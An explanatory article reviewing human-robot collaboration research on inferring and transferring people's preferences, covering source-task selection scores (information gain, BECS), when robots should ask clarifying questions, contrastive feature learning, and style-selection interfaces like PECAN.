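The researchers also recruited 119 people online, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams scored higher with the new agent than with either of two comparison agents. Participants also rated it higher for fluency and trust than the simpler comparison agent, which had trained with a varied set of partners but did not try to identify their strategies.

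Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can adapt only to partners who behave like those in its training data. The agent also trained on the same game it later played with people. The study therefore shows that an agent can adjust to a new partner in a familiar task, which is a different problem from carrying one person's preference into a new task.

The other issue is when a question is worth the interruption. The 2023 robot asks about features only after a large mistake. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, studied a household robot that decides before each action whether it knows enough to help or should first ask what the person wants. They score the robot with a measure they call clarification utility:

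U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This measure penalizes questions heavily. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking scores 0.8, and one that asks a question every four steps has to be right every time to match it. The feature questions in the USC follow-up would have raised the robot's score as long as it asked no more than three in a 17-step build. With three, the score would be 0.84 / (1 + 3/17) = 0.714, just above the 0.71 of the robot that could not add features. This calculation leaves out the confirmations that both robots needed at every step.

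Nikolaidis and his colleagues tested several ways for a robot to decide when to ask a question, using 10 simulated people in household scenes over several days. Robots that could ask generally did better than those that could not, but asking more often did not reliably improve the trade-off. A language model that decided from a few worked examples was accurate but asked the most questions. Two methods that learned from experience when to ask were also accurate and asked fewer questions.

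The simulated people always answered with their true intention or need. A real worker may find the USC robot's question harder to answer, because it asks for the reason behind a choice, and people don't always know why they picked up one part before another.

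## Can the short task and the features be chosen without an expert?

In the 2022 and 2023 studies, the researchers supplied both the source task and the list of features by hand. Nemlekar and colleagues adjusted the 2022 source task in pilot studies until people found each step as easy or as hard as intended. A company with many products would have to repeat this work for each one. In 2023, Dawson reported that the lab planned to automate the design of source tasks. The following year, in their paper on selecting source tasks, Nemlekar and colleagues had a computer generate hundreds of small candidate tasks and score each one before anybody tried it.

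### Why many weights fit one demonstration

A useful source task narrows down a person's weights, but a demonstration always leaves many possible weights. Some of this ambiguity is harmless because doubling every weight never changes which order scores highest; only the ratios between weights matter. The researchers remove this ambiguity by considering only positive weights whose squares add up to 1. With two features, the possible weights lie on a quarter of a circle, and each point represents a different balance between the features.

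The remaining ambiguity comes from the task. In the earlier three-job task, with efforts of 1, 2 and 4, a robot that sees someone choose abc over bac can infer only that the person's same-part weight is less than half their late-effort weight.

A behavioural equivalence class is a set of weights that produce the same behaviour in a given task. This task has two classes. Nemlekar and colleagues compare behaviour by feature totals, so two different orders with equal totals count as the same behaviour, even if the robot would have to fetch the parts in a different sequence.

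### Scoring a source task

Information gain measures how finely a source task divides people's weights into classes:

H = −(P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂ + …)

Here P₁, P₂ and so on are the shares of all possible weights that fall into each class. The formula gives the entropy of the classes in bits. It is 0 if everyone behaves the same way, 1 if people divide evenly into two classes, and higher if they divide evenly into more.

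If weights are spread evenly over the quarter circle, the line between abc and bac lies at 26.6 of the 90 degrees, so the classes contain 29.5% and 70.5% of the weights and the task gives 0.88 bits. If a and b share the part instead, order abc both leaves the most effort until late and stays on the same part once, so everyone chooses it and the task gives 0 bits.

Information gain takes no account of the target task. A source task may separate people who would behave identically in the target, which can make it longer without improving the predictions. Behavioural equivalence classes similarity (BECS) avoids this problem:

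BECS = the average, over all weights w, of the share of w's source-task class that is also in w's target-task class

BECS is the chance that a set of weights that fits a person's behaviour in the source task also reproduces their behaviour in the target task. The person is chosen at random, and the weights are chosen at random from all the sets that fit what that person did in the source task.

Suppose the target has three jobs with efforts of 1, 3 and 6, and the first and last share a part. Staying on the part now worsens the late-effort score by 1 point instead of 0.5, so the classes divide where the two weights are equal, at 45 degrees, and half the people choose each order.

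The 29.5% of people who chose abc in the source task are all below 45 degrees, so any weights that fit their choice predict the target correctly. The 70.5% who chose bac include people below 45 degrees (20.5% of everyone) and people above it (50% of everyone). Weights drawn at random from those that fit bac predict the target correctly 29% of the time for people below 45 degrees and 71% of the time for people above it. BECS is therefore 0.295 × 1 + 0.205 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.71.

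| Source task | Information gain | BECS for this target |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts 1, 2, 4; first and last jobs share a part | 0.88 bits | 0.71 |
| Efforts 1, 2, 4; first two jobs share a part | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Efforts 2, 4, 8; first and last jobs share a part | 1 bit | 1.00 |

The robot learns nothing from the task in the second row, so it can only guess between two equally common orders. In the third row, doubling the efforts moves the dividing line to 45 degrees, which is where it has to be for the target.

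For a fixed target, Nemlekar and colleagues recommend the shortest source task with the highest BECS. If the target will keep changing but the features stay the same, they recommend the shortest of the most informative tasks. Neither score requires a demonstration, but both assume in practice that every balance of weights is equally common. If most workers had similar weights, a source task could divide the quarter circle neatly and still fail to distinguish those workers.

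### Do higher scores lead to better predictions?

The researchers generated 512 source tasks of two or four steps and 128 target tasks of four to ten steps. Simulated people with known weights did each source task, and the robot used what it learned to predict their actions in the target tasks. Information gain explained 93% of the variance in prediction accuracy across source tasks.

The best short task depends on what the person will build afterwards. For one ten-step target, a two-step source task led to better predictions than a more informative four-step task, because the two-step task's classes matched the target's more closely. BECS had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy for that target. For another target, the four-step task had the higher BECS, 0.98 against 0.77.

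Still, the two scores mostly agreed. The test statistics for the first target imply that BECS alone explained about 97% of the variance and information gain alone about 94%. The simulated people also followed the robot's model exactly, always choosing the order with the highest weighted total, which real people may not do.

In the next test, 22 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played an online assembly game. The target task was to build a satellite in 14 steps, and the source tasks were the most and least informative of 256 six-step candidates. The least informative task forced everyone to follow the same order.

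Accuracy on the target task was 0.42 after the most informative source task and 0.36 after the least informative (p = 0.048). The difference is less than one step in 14, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test statistic, is barely above zero. The researchers noticed that a fair number of players often changed their preferences between tasks or ordered their steps poorly. Better source tasks can't fix the problem of changing preferences, since even perfect knowledge of someone's weights in one task is little help if they use different weights in the next.

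The researchers acknowledge that the least informative task was easy to beat. For their last test, they chose a weaker task that still let people do the steps in any order. The two source tasks came from 600 candidates and had BECS scores of 0.47 and 0.15. Nineteen USC students did both six-step tasks and then built the 17-step model aeroplane, with a robot arm bringing the parts they requested. The researchers calculated the predictions afterwards.

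Accuracy was 0.81 after the higher-scoring task and 0.75 after the other (p = 0.020), a difference of about one step. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy can be 0.81 when BECS is only 0.47 because BECS requires the feature totals for the whole build to match, while accuracy counts each correct step.

The weaker task contained all four types of bolt and wire step from the 2022 source task, but steps that needed the same tool always needed the same part too. If a person did two screwing steps in a row, the robot could not infer whether they wanted to keep the screwdriver or stay on the part. These preferences can conflict in the aeroplane task, so the robot has to learn which matters more.

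The higher-scoring task left out one type of step but had two pairs of steps that used the same tool on different parts. Separating two preferences that usually go together was more useful here than including every type of step, as the weaker task did. A person designing a source task might naturally try to include every type.

### What the experts still had to do

The study did not include the source task that the lab designed by hand in 2022, so it does not show whether automatic selection is as good as an expert's. Accuracy after the higher-scoring task was between the figures for transferred weights in the 2022 and 2023 studies, but the participants, features and procedures differed.

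The computer also selected only a description of a task, such as which type of step to do on which box. The researchers then had to build the physical version, and they note that building one for each of many target tasks could be burdensome. A single general source task could reduce the work, but they have not worked out how to find one for target tasks that involve different features.

They also still wrote the features by hand. They based the aeroplane's features on a pilot study in which people built the aeroplane itself. A team building a one-off satellite cannot run such a pilot. Both scores depend on the feature list. A source task could have a perfect BECS and still reveal nothing about a worry missing from the list, just as the 2023 robot could ask only about features that Nemlekar and colleagues had prepared.

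### Learning features from what people explore

A robot can instead learn the features from data. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) does this for a small wheeled robot that finds lost objects. Its method, CLEA, uses the choices people make while customizing the robot, so nobody has to label data separately.

Twenty-five people designed signals for the robot, such as one to show that it was searching. They browsed a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, seeing up to 100 options at a time, and tried the ones that interested them, about 73 each on average. CLEA treats the options a person tried as one group and those they ignored as another.

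A neural network turns each option into a list of numbers, which serve as its features. During training, the algorithm repeatedly takes two options from one group and one from the other, and calculates a penalty:

penalty = max(distance within the pair − distance to the odd one out + margin, 0)

If the pair are 2 units apart, the odd one out is 1.5 units from one of them, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 1.5. The algorithm also calculates a penalty using the odd one out's distance from the other member of the pair. Training adjusts the network to reduce these penalties, which moves options that people treated alike closer together.

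The features can be reused for new people, but each person's preferences must be learned separately. To test the features, the researchers had 42 other people rank options from the same database. They used 70% of each person's data to learn that person's preferences and the rest to test the predictions. For videos and sounds, the predictions were most accurate with features from CLEA combined with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. For head movements, CLEA did no better than an untrained network with random settings.

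The researchers also tried a weighted sum of features, the form of reward function used in the assembly studies. They compared seven ways of obtaining features, three of which used CLEA, for each type of signal and five different numbers of features. A method that used CLEA recovered people's preferences best in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but CLEA alone was best in only one. In the other 12, the best method combined CLEA with an autoencoder or a variant of one. The researchers say that only experiments can determine which combination is best.

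The results therefore suggest that one group's exploration can provide useful features for another group. They do not show that a person's preference carries over to a new task, because each new person still had to rank options before the robot could learn what they liked. Using CLEA for assembly would also require people to browse many ways of building something. A robot with learned features could not easily ask a worker whether "keeping the same part" mattered, because those features are unnamed numbers.

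### Letting people choose a style

A robot can also avoid inferring the preference. Nemlekar's lecture slides, *Simplifying Robot Personalization*, present two ways to make robots easier to personalize: learning from simpler tasks, for collaborative assembly, and giving people intuitive interfaces, for household tasks. The slides' example of an intuitive interface is PECAN, which Nemlekar developed at Virginia Tech.

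In *PECAN*, Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024) use "style" to mean how a robot does a task, such as how far its arm stays from the person. A neural network compresses each demonstrated motion into one code for the task and another for the style, and a second network reconstructs the motion from both. People label only the most extreme examples of each style. Training pushes these examples to opposite ends of a scale, and each end means the same thing in every task. The person then picks a style with a slider or by clicking on a square.

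PECAN transfers the meaning of each position on the scale between tasks, but every task needs its own demonstrations, including the extremes. In a study with 14 people, a robot arm handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee. Participants practised with the slider on the first two tasks, where they could preview the motion, and then used it for pouring without a preview. They needed fewer attempts than with an earlier method whose slider was less consistent between tasks (p < 0.01). However, each participant had already guided the arm through both extremes of pouring, so the task was not new to the robot.

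Nemlekar and colleagues also compared two systems for choosing a driving style in a simulator. One let people click on a style, while the other showed them pairs of drives and inferred the style from their choices. Ten people without practice needed 6.1 clicks or 7.2 choices on average, a difference that was not significant. Ten others, who first practised with both systems for 10 minutes, needed 2.1 clicks or 3.9 choices per style (p < 0.01), and nine of them preferred clicking.

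These results favour direct choice for people who know what they want. But the researchers told participants which speed and following distance to aim for, so the study did not test whether people could find their own preferred style.

Some participants also disliked that equal movements across the square did not produce equal changes in driving. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training the robot so that distances on the scale are proportional to differences in motion. A language model then picks a position from the person's words, such as a request to wipe more gently. The robot needs labels only for two opposite extremes, but it still needs 30 demonstrations for wiping a table in simulation and 15 for folding a T-shirt with a person.

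### Labelling the new task automatically

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, by a different group, goes further in transferring styles between tasks. The style names keep their meanings from one task to the next, so the robot can label demonstrations of a new task itself.

In simulation, the researchers tested five pairs of styles, such as grasping an object high or low. For each pair, the robot learned from eight tasks with 100 labelled demonstrations per style, then received 100 unlabelled demonstrations of a new task. It labelled 96.4% of these correctly. After training on them, it followed the requested style 83.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a robot trained without the automatic labels. The 83.8% is the average of the results for the five pairs, though the paper's abstract gives it as 84.8%.

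The researchers tested larger changes of task on a real robot arm. Styles learned from carrying objects around an obstacle transferred to pushing a bowl, and styles learned from air hockey transferred to billiards. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 for the robot trained without labels. Guessing between two styles would succeed in about 20.

In a further experiment, training without labels made the robot lose styles it had already transferred to new tasks. Before any training on two new simulated tasks, the robot followed the requested style 80% and 88% of the time, but it completed the tasks less reliably than after training. Training on unlabelled demonstrations reduced style-following to 52% and 50%, about what guessing would achieve. With automatic labels, it was 83% and 90%.

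In both PECAN and Self-Labeled Preference Transfer, the person selects the style, so the robot does not infer a personal preference from behaviour. This works because the preference concerns the robot's movements, and the robot can carry out whatever the person selects. In assembly, the preference concerns what the person will do next, which the robot has to predict. A worker could still state a general priority, such as staying on the same part, and the robot could turn it into weights without a source task. Participants in the 2022 study explained their priorities after each task, so the researchers could have tested whether those explanations predicted the aeroplane build as well as the learned weights did.
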